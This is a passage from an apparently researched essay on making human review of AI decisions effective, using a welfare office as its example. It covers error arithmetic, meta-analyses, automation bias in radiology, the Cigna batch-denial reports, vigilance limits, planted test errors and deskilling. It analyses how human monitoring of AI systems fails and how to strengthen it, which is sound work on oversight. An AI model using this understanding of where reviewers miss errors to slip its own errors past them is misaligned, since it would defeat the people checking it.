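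Each arm of the test has to resemble real work. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) discuss a comparison on 304 difficult published medical cases, in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80 per cent correctly and 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. The physicians were generalists and were not allowed to use search engines or ask colleagues. So an assessor who normally telephones employers should be able to do so in the test.

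The office should also use its own claims to measure the system's errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a commercial sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors using the system had failed to notice how bad it was because each saw one alert at a time.

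### When a reviewer helps

A reviewer can fix the system's errors, but she can also overrule it when it was right. Three numbers determine which effect is larger:

- **e** is the share of cases in which the system errs.
- **d** is the share of those errors that the reviewer fixes.
- **f** is the share of the system's correct outputs that she spoils.

Without review, the share of wrong decisions is e. With review, it is

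e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

The first part is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she introduces. Review reduces the total only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the system gets 8 per cent of 1,000 claims wrong, and an assessor who reviews them all corrects half of its errors but changes 4 per cent of its correct decisions to wrong ones. She fixes 40 of the 80 errors and introduces about 37 new ones among the 920 correct decisions, which leaves about 77 errors. At three minutes a claim, the office pays for 50 hours of work to remove about three errors. Counting only her 40 corrections would greatly overstate how much she improves the result.

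If the system errs in only 2 per cent of claims, there are 20 errors to fix. An assessor who still spoils 4 per cent of correct decisions adds 39. Even if she caught all 20, the office would end up with nearly twice as many errors as it had without her. Rearranging the condition gives the error rate above which review helps:

e > f ÷ (d + f)

An assessor who fixes half the system's errors and spoils 4 per cent of its correct decisions reduces the total number of errors only if the system's error rate is above about 7.4 per cent. For an assessor who fixes every error but spoils the same 4 per cent of correct decisions, the threshold is about 3.8 per cent.

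An assessor can lower f by overruling the system less often, but she will then fix fewer errors too. Suppose she becomes no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, but overrules only when she is nearly certain, so that she spoils one correct decision in a thousand. The standard signal detection model predicts that she will then fix about 9 per cent of the errors. If the system gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, she fixes about two and spoils one, which is a slight improvement, but she still has to read all 1,000 claims. A reviewer who has better evidence than the system, such as the cleaner's payslips, can avoid this trade-off because she is better able to tell right decisions from wrong ones.

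These numbers also change when the system changes. If its error rate (e) falls, the share of errors that people catch (d) may fall too, because people are worse at catching rare errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) sees the same risk for clinicians.

The office can get all three from records of the combined arm, as long as it keeps the system's proposal, the final decision and the right answer for each claim. But a small net effect is hard to measure. In the example with 80 errors, chance alone could easily move the measured gain of three errors by 17 in either direction. To detect that gain reliably, the office would need almost 60,000 claims with known answers. Collecting them would not be worthwhile, since a benefit that small would not justify the assessor's time. A test of 1,000 claims is enough to detect a benefit worth paying for.

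### What an average leaves out

The formula counts every error as equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail as examples of work in which rare errors can be extremely costly, so that a person may be worth having even if the AI is more accurate on average. A deployer can build this into the condition by weighting each side:

e × d × (harm of an error she fixes) > (1 − e) × f × (harm of an error she causes)

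The system that errs in 2 per cent of claims makes 20 errors in 1,000. An assessor who fixes 10 of them but spoils 39 correct decisions breaks even if the errors she fixes are on average about four times as harmful as those she causes. If the errors she fixes would have led to evictions and those she causes lead to week-long delays, she is well worth her salary. But the office has to check that she catches the grave errors, rather than assume she will because they are grave. If such an error occurs once in 5,000 claims, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, so the office would have to plant some.

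An average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 claimants have irregular paydays, and that the system gets 10 of their claims wrong, along with 10 of the other 950. Its overall error rate is still 2 per cent. The same assessor adds about 29 errors if she reviews everybody, but removes about three if she reviews only the 50. The office would discover this only if it calculated e, d and f separately for the groups it has reason to worry about.

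Sometimes the standard for judging decisions is unfair. Sánchez describes an algorithm that American health organisations used to pick patients for extra care. It used predicted medical spending as a measure of illness, although hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients who are equally ill. When researchers simulated a version that measured illness directly, the share of Black patients among those picked rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In a three-arm test with spending as the right answer, the original algorithm would have passed, and a doctor's corrections to it would have been counted as mistakes.

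Accuracy also doesn't measure whether anyone listened to the claimant. Someone who has lost her rent support may want to explain herself to a person who can answer, whatever that does to the error rate. An office can reasonably decide that this is worth a few extra mistakes, but then it should pay for conversations. An assessor who approves claims from a screen at three minutes each doesn't talk with claimants, so the value of being heard doesn't justify her job if she fails the accuracy test.

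### What 420 papers found

Few deployers will have run such a test before they have to choose, so researchers' experiments are the next best guide. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the experiments, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new experiments.

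The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and the quality of writing, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g:

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of g = 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), a measure that includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it.

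The person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). This figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because the other researchers never tested the AI alone. More than nine in ten of all the results therefore can't show whether the person added anything.

The same team's 2024 analysis had similar results. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23). Margondai and colleagues cautioned in July 2026 that those results described simple classifiers and might not apply to current systems. The newer analysis largely answers that concern, since its studies all involve generative AI and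 hardly overlap with the earlier ones. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't mean that teams are getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

In both analyses, the results depended a lot on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In the 2024 studies, adding AI produced synergy of 0.46 when the person was better, while adding the person produced a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. Augmentation was larger when the AI was the stronger partner. These findings are compatible because a stronger AI can improve the person's result even when the two together do worse than the AI alone.

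Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that augmentation and synergy were both greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 set had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in that set, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision, which is the form human oversight takes in most laws. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference in 2024 but were associated with greater augmentation in 2026. In the 2024 set, combinations showed losses on decision tasks, where participants chose from fixed options, and did better when people had to create something.

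These patterns are tentative. The researchers tested each feature separately, without correcting for the number they tested, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that 0.53 is too high. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average can't predict what will happen in a particular office. AI agents read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. However, an agent built on another company's model agreed with 90 per cent of the first screening decisions and 83 per cent of the later ones, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked.

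Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) raise a more interesting objection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants typically did about 30 tasks in a single session, without practice, and were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 papers included conditions with this feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

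Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI could do together. They may be right, but none of the 74 papers deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. The more pessimistic figure may be a better guide to actual offices, because recruiters rarely get such feedback and assessors hear about a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals.

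Deployers should therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a reviewer will improve on a system that already outperforms her.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Medicine has the most detailed evidence on d and f, because researchers there have deliberately given doctors wrong advice. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

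An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them.

Explanations have not reliably kept wrong AI advice from misleading clinicians. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported on an experiment in which physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with AI advice. When the AI pointed to the part of the image behind its answer, physicians were right 92.8 per cent of the time if the advice was correct and 23.6 per cent if it was wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, in which systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than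 11 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced that loss only to about 9 points. An ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by a little over 4 points.

A study of knee scans found the opposite, although people tend to cite it as evidence that human oversight fails. Forty clinicians each looked for torn ligaments in 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and their errors fell from about 1,020 to 290 in 8,000 readings. Bauer (2026) leaves out this improvement in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI, and uses the study to show human oversight failing, because automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors that clinicians made with AI. That share represents 132 errors in which the clinician was right without AI but followed its wrong answer when using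 it, while the AI also corrected 833 mistakes.

The study's breakdown of right and wrong answers implies that the AI alone was right about 91 per cent of the time. The clinicians with AI therefore did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone, which makes this a case of synergy. They made far fewer errors with the AI, but automation bias accounted for nearly half of those that remained. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, so a deployer can't detect automation bias by asking its staff.

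The published figures are enough to estimate d and f for these experiments, and from them the error rate above which review would help.

| Experiment | AI errors fixed (d) | Correct AI outputs spoiled (f) | Review helps if the AI errs in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% of cases |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
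| Chest X-rays, AI points to part of the image | 24% | 7% | 23% |
| Knee scans | 67% | 0.7% | 1% |

The last column assumes that doctors would behave the same way if the AI's accuracy changed, which they might not. The scoring in the mammogram rows is also harsh, since radiologists had to choose among several categories and a near miss counted as an error. Still, the differences are huge. The AI erred on about 9 per cent of the knee scans, and review was clearly worthwhile. But a radiology department with readers like those in the other rows would get better results from a system with that error rate if they did not review its output.

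The origin of the errors may be part of the explanation. In the knee study, the AI made its own mistakes and displayed its confidence, and the clinicians had seen examples of it going wrong. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers planted wrong answers after teaching the radiologists to trust the source. Planted errors show how badly people can be misled, but to measure how often a particular system will mislead them, the deployer has to use the errors that system makes.

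### Doctors with language models

A language model gives a doctor a whole diagnosis in fluent prose, which is harder to check than a mark on a scan. In a randomised trial published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through complicated written cases. All had their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 74 per cent without the model and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent.

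The doctors had access to an AI that was much better at the exercise than they were, but it barely helped them. The trial did not establish why, though the researchers suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez adds that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor can't easily tell when to defer to the AI. By contrast, a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it.

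The test left out a large part of a doctor's work, because the fictional patients had already been examined and the relevant facts written down. The result therefore doesn't show that the doctors were unnecessary. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4, and doctors may have become better at using them. But a better model widens the gap between what the AI can do alone and what the pair achieves unless doctors also learn when to accept its advice.

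Training may not be enough for that. In another randomised trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. Half of them received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases, and reasoned less accurately as a result. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. In a further experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

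One way to avoid the problem is to keep the doctor from seeing the AI's advice. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues compared diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models on more than 2,100 short case descriptions with known answers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, mixed groups of people and models were the most accurate, especially on open-ended questions. The study simulated these groups by combining separate diagnoses, so no member could defer to another. Berger and colleagues likewise describe synergy as well documented when independent human and AI judgments are combined statistically. With this approach, however, a person has to do the whole job every time, so the deployer saves no labour.

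### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial enrolled almost 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 and randomly assigned half of them to AI-supported screening instead. An AI system gave each of their examinations a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

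Radiologists working this way found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, without a significant rise in false alarms. They also did 44 per cent less reading, mostly because about 90 per cent of the examinations went to a single reader. The average examination therefore needed 1.1 readings instead of two.

Screening with AI detected more cancers, but the single readers might also have missed more, so the researchers followed the women for two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it did. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the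 AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

Ordinary screening programmes have had similar gains, though without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings while false positives fell. It also cites a German study of 463,094 women, in which the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

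Unlike most of the experiments in the meta-analyses, MASAI used AI mainly to allocate radiologists' time. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second reader, whom Swedish hospitals struggle to recruit, read those most likely to show cancer. A welfare office could similarly have one assessor review every refusal and a second review those most likely to be wrong. It would need a risk score that picks out claims like the cleaner's.

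The trial doesn't prove synergy, because it had no group in which the AI read alone. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, made that comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. The radiologist seems to have added something to the AI, but the margins of error are wide, and the true difference could be very small. The MASAI researchers also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

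A deployer that passes a test like these should repeat it, because the people change as well as the software. In four Polish clinics, experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI. In the months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. Margondai and colleagues note that critics dispute whether the endoscopists had lost any skill, since the patients before and after differed and only 19 endoscopists took part. If they had, a later test would have overstated the AI's benefit, because augmentation grows when the person alone gets worse. The office should therefore keep its assessors' results from before it introduced the system, and compare later results with those too.

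## Designing the work so that reviewers catch errors

If a test shows that its assessors add little, the welfare office can change how they work before giving up on them. It controls what the assessors see and when, which claims they get, how fast they must clear those claims, and what happens to an assessor who disagrees with the system. Researchers have tested some of these choices much more thoroughly than others, and the best-known remedy has done worse in later trials than its reputation suggests.

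### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

That remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. An assessor who has already concluded that the cleaner qualifies for help should be slower to accept the AI's refusal. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can go on.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these devices on 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals. A simulated AI, right 75 per cent of the time, suggested what to swap. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

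When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing functions, people followed the wrong suggestion 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, but people without AI found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of the same meals.

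Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57 per cent correct against 56). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. People had become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad, and on these numbers forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The three devices did not differ clearly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two.

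Professionals have gained less from recording their own answers before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image, and eight had to record their own findings first. Those eight then revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. On the findings whose correct answer was least in doubt, the group that answered first was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 against 96). The study was too small to establish that these differences are real. If they are, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6 per cent.

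In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs. The doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI answered first and 82 per cent when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75 per cent that doctors scored with ordinary references. The model was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. An office that wants an independent second opinion should therefore run the system before the assessor types anything.

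The most worrying result comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI they believed was 96 per cent accurate. They made the AI less accurate in stages, until its last ten answers were all wrong.

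The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. In the last stage, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer did worse (52 per cent) than those who saw it first (65 per cent). Their initial answers had not become less accurate, so they were giving up correct judgments for the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in themselves had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned the decline without being asked. Few real systems fail so completely within forty cases, but a slower failure would presumably be harder to notice.

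*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

What a reviewer is asked to think about may matter more than when she thinks about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to look for the assumptions behind a plan reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Participants preferred a prompt that asked what would happen if a step changed, although it helped less. Using both prompts seemed no better than using one, and perhaps worse. For the cleaner's claim, the reviewer could similarly be asked what period each payment covers, because the system made a wrong assumption about that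 period.

On this evidence, the office shouldn't rely on having the assessor answer first to catch errors. This also takes a lot of work, since she has to decide every claim from the documents. It makes more sense for a sample of claims, where the office could use her unaided answers to measure how accurate she and the system currently are.

### What the screen shows

Explanations take less effort, but they have done little to protect doctors from bad advice, and other studies give little reason to expect more of them. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Also seeing which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5 per cent, a further gain that could be due to chance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring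 decisions, people followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often when it gave its reasoning in text.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a plausible reason for this record. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. A paragraph on why the cleaner earns too much takes almost as long to check as the claim itself, but a reviewer can check a line like "two payments, 2 March and 30 March, both counted as one month's pay" in seconds.

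The screen should also avoid showing assessors a direct rebuttal of their answers. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants gave an answer and then read why the AI's suggestion was better than theirs. They relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suspect that the rebuttal was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first.

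Showing reviewers the AI's confidence score has had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who could see the AI's confidence relied less on its wrong answers, but reflecting on their own confidence had little effect. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding a confidence score to an explanation. A score can help only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the decisions marked "90 per cent" are right. The office can check this in its samples. Even a score that is calibrated on average would probably be high for the cleaner's claim, because the sum is simple.

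It would be better to display the system's recent accuracy on claims of the same kind. An assessor who reads that the system got a fifth of irregular-payday claims wrong last quarter knows to check such claims closely. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment knew only a high overall accuracy figure that no longer applied.

### Which cases reach her, and how many

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops where they asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly, or making sure that borderline answers were graded fairly. The researchers recorded what participants thought of the work, not how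 many errors they caught.

Research on visual search gives a stronger reason to concentrate the errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools among other objects missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

Suppose 300 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims include payments four weeks apart, and all 50 payday errors are among them. An assessor who receives only those 300 finds an error in one claim in six instead of one in 200, and can decide them all from the documents in 100 hours. But the office has to know about the fault before it can write a rule that selects these claims, so it still needs someone to recheck a random sample.

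None of these measures helps a reviewer who has no time to examine the case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not cover for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and a former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

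Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody was refused care.

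The reported figures make it easy to work out what a proper review would have required:

300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

300,000 claims × 5 minutes = 25,000 hours

If each review had taken five minutes, Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors, each working 160 hours a month for two months and doing nothing else. If a quarter of their time went on breaks, training and meetings, it would have needed about 104. The reviews as reported took less than one doctor's working month in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken her more than five years at five minutes each.

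Five minutes of review costs only $12.50 per claim if a doctor's time costs $150 an hour. Cigna once estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. Reviewing each of those for five minutes would cost about $220,000, less than a tenth of the saving. But doctors' time is only part of the expense. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. An insurer that cannot afford to examine a small claim could pay it, as Cigna had been doing with the nerve test.

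Patients sued Cigna in 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, a federal judge later accepted that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Other plaintiffs remain in the case. In August 2026 the two sides were still taking evidence from witnesses, and the trial was set for November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

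### How long she works, and how to tell whether she is awake

Mackworth's wartime experiments suggested half an hour as the limit for watching a dull display. Airports have newer evidence because they continually test their baggage screeners. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, she sees a message that it was fake, and if she passes the bag, she sees a message showing what she missed. The software records the result either way.

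Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, analysed four months of these results. Screeners caught fewer fake threats on longer shifts with heavy traffic, and on busy shifts the decline began within the first 10 minutes. European Union rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images.

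An assessor who sets her own pace can probably last longer than that. The office can test this by planting errors and comparing how many she catches just after a break with how many she catches an hour later. It would take old claims with known answers, attach a wrong decision to each and mix them with the day's work. The software must remove each planted claim before a letter goes out. To keep assessors' trust in the system, the office should tell them about the practice and reveal each planted claim as soon as an assessor has decided it, as airports do.

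Planted errors may also improve performance, because they make errors less rare and give the assessor feedback she would otherwise seldom get. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people catch rare targets afterwards. People miss rare targets in large part because they are reluctant to report a target. Assessors who become more willing to report errors may also overrule more correct decisions, so the office has to count those too.

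The results are too noisy to rank individuals. If an assessor catches 28 of 40 planted errors in a quarter, her score is 70 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Planted errors also cannot measure how well she catches faults that nobody has thought of, such as the problem with four-weekly pay in an office that had never noticed it.

### What it costs to disagree

Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who stopped to open files would have looked slow. The welfare office could create the same pressure by accident. An assessor might need 3 minutes to approve a claim but 15 to overrule the system, because she has to phone an employer and write up her reasons. She could approve five claims in that time, so a manager who measures productivity by counting claims will rank the assessors who catch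 errors lowest.

Besides quotas, high-quality AI can also lead people to check less. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each, and gave some of them AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs, followed its recommendations more readily, and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

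A simple calculation shows why effort might fall as the AI improves. Suppose that checking a claim properly costs the assessor an effort c, and that catching an error is worth b to her, in pay, praise or satisfaction. As before, e is the share of claims that the system gets wrong and d the share of those errors that she catches. Checking is worth her while only if

b > c ÷ (e × d)

If an assessor catches half the errors, b must be at least 25 times c when the system errs in 8 per cent of claims, and 100 times c when it errs in 2 per cent. An office that installs a better system and changes nothing else therefore gives its assessors less reason to check it. The office can offset this by raising b or lowering c.

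Paying people for accuracy seems to help, at least in experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn a bonus for doing the task correctly. If the office pays bonuses, it should base them on accuracy on rechecked claims, which counts both accepting a wrong decision and overturning a correct one. A bonus for every refusal overturned would encourage assessors to overturn correct refusals. Mitchell and colleagues would also drop volume targets and not give the checking to anyone who benefits when the AI's output gets through.

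It is often easier to lower c, the added burden of changing a decision rather than approving it. The assessor should be able to do either on the same screen with the same number of clicks. If the office wants written reasons, it should ask for a sentence in both cases. Nevada's plan would raise c by investigating referees who rewrite an AI's draft ruling but not those who sign it.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

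Better incentives won't help an assessor who has forgotten how to decide a claim. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of Polish endoscopists, is the best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional's skill. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four clinics introduced AI with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Unaided detection dropped, which alarmed many people because each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

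Lost skill may not be the main explanation. The clinics' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even when they used the AI in the second period, they found precancerous growths in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the 28.4 per cent from before the clinics introduced it. This suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed as well. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have got into the habit of relying on the AI to highlight growths, in which case a few weeks without it might restore their performance. A randomised trial that followed doctors for a year or more could distinguish between these explanations.

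The office needn't wait for one before having assessors regularly practise deciding claims without the system, because this takes little extra time. An assessor who does so one day a fortnight spends a tenth of her working time on practice and decides about 24 claims. Those claims needed deciding anyway, so the office loses only the time that the system would have saved. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, argues that employers should make such practice compulsory, as airlines do.

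Rotation can serve the same purpose if people move between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Moving an assessor to unrelated work would rest her attention but wouldn't maintain her judgment. New staff need more unaided work than experienced staff because they haven't developed the skill yet. Schlicker and colleagues think that recording an answer first may also preserve diagnostic skill, even though it didn't help the physicians in their study catch the AI's errors. Nobody in these sources has measured how much practice is enough, so the office should test its assessors without the system every few months and add practice if their accuracy drops.

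### Signs that review has failed

A manager who sees that assessors almost never overrule the system should be suspicious, but interpreting the override rate also requires an estimate of how many proposed decisions were wrong. Suppose assessors overrule 2 of 2,000 proposed decisions. If an independent recheck suggests that about 40 were wrong, the assessors are missing nearly all the errors. If it finds only two errors, the system is very accurate and the assessors may have caught both. A higher override rate, such as 2 per cent, is not necessarily better, because the assessors could have overruled only correct decisions.

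Very short review times are harder to excuse, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But averages can hide them. An assessor who approves 90 claims in five seconds each and spends half an hour on each of ten others averages about three minutes, which is what her manager expects. She may have picked out the ten that needed attention, or she may have approved the cleaner's claim without checking it properly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approvals stay constant, and whether people take longer over complicated cases. They also suggest watching for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A minimum review time is less useful, because an assessor can leave a claim open while she answers her email.

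Missed planted errors are the most direct evidence that review is failing, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. Every assessor will catch an error as obvious as a monthly rent of £60,000. If the office reuses old claims, assessors may recognise them by their dates and catch every planted error while missing real ones. A low score may show only that the screen hides the evidence, in which case retraining the assessor would not help.

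All these records are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers may be tempted to use them for appraisals. People who know that a number will count against them soon learn how to improve it. For example, an assessor who hears that a low override rate looks bad can overrule one claim in fifty at random, so whoever rechecks the approvals should also recheck the overrides.

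## Writing a legal duty that a signature cannot satisfy

The welfare office could take all of these steps voluntarily, but most of them would use up some of the assessors' time that it bought the system to save. A legislature can make the steps compulsory if it describes real review in terms an inspector could check. Requiring a person to approve every refusal is not enough, because Cigna's doctors, according to former employees, did approve every denial, fifty at a time. Article 22 of the GDPR left the same gap by covering only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the policies in Green's survey that called for "meaningful" involvement never defined it precisely. The EU, Colorado, California and the United Kingdom have since passed laws that go further, each in a different way.

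### The EU AI Act

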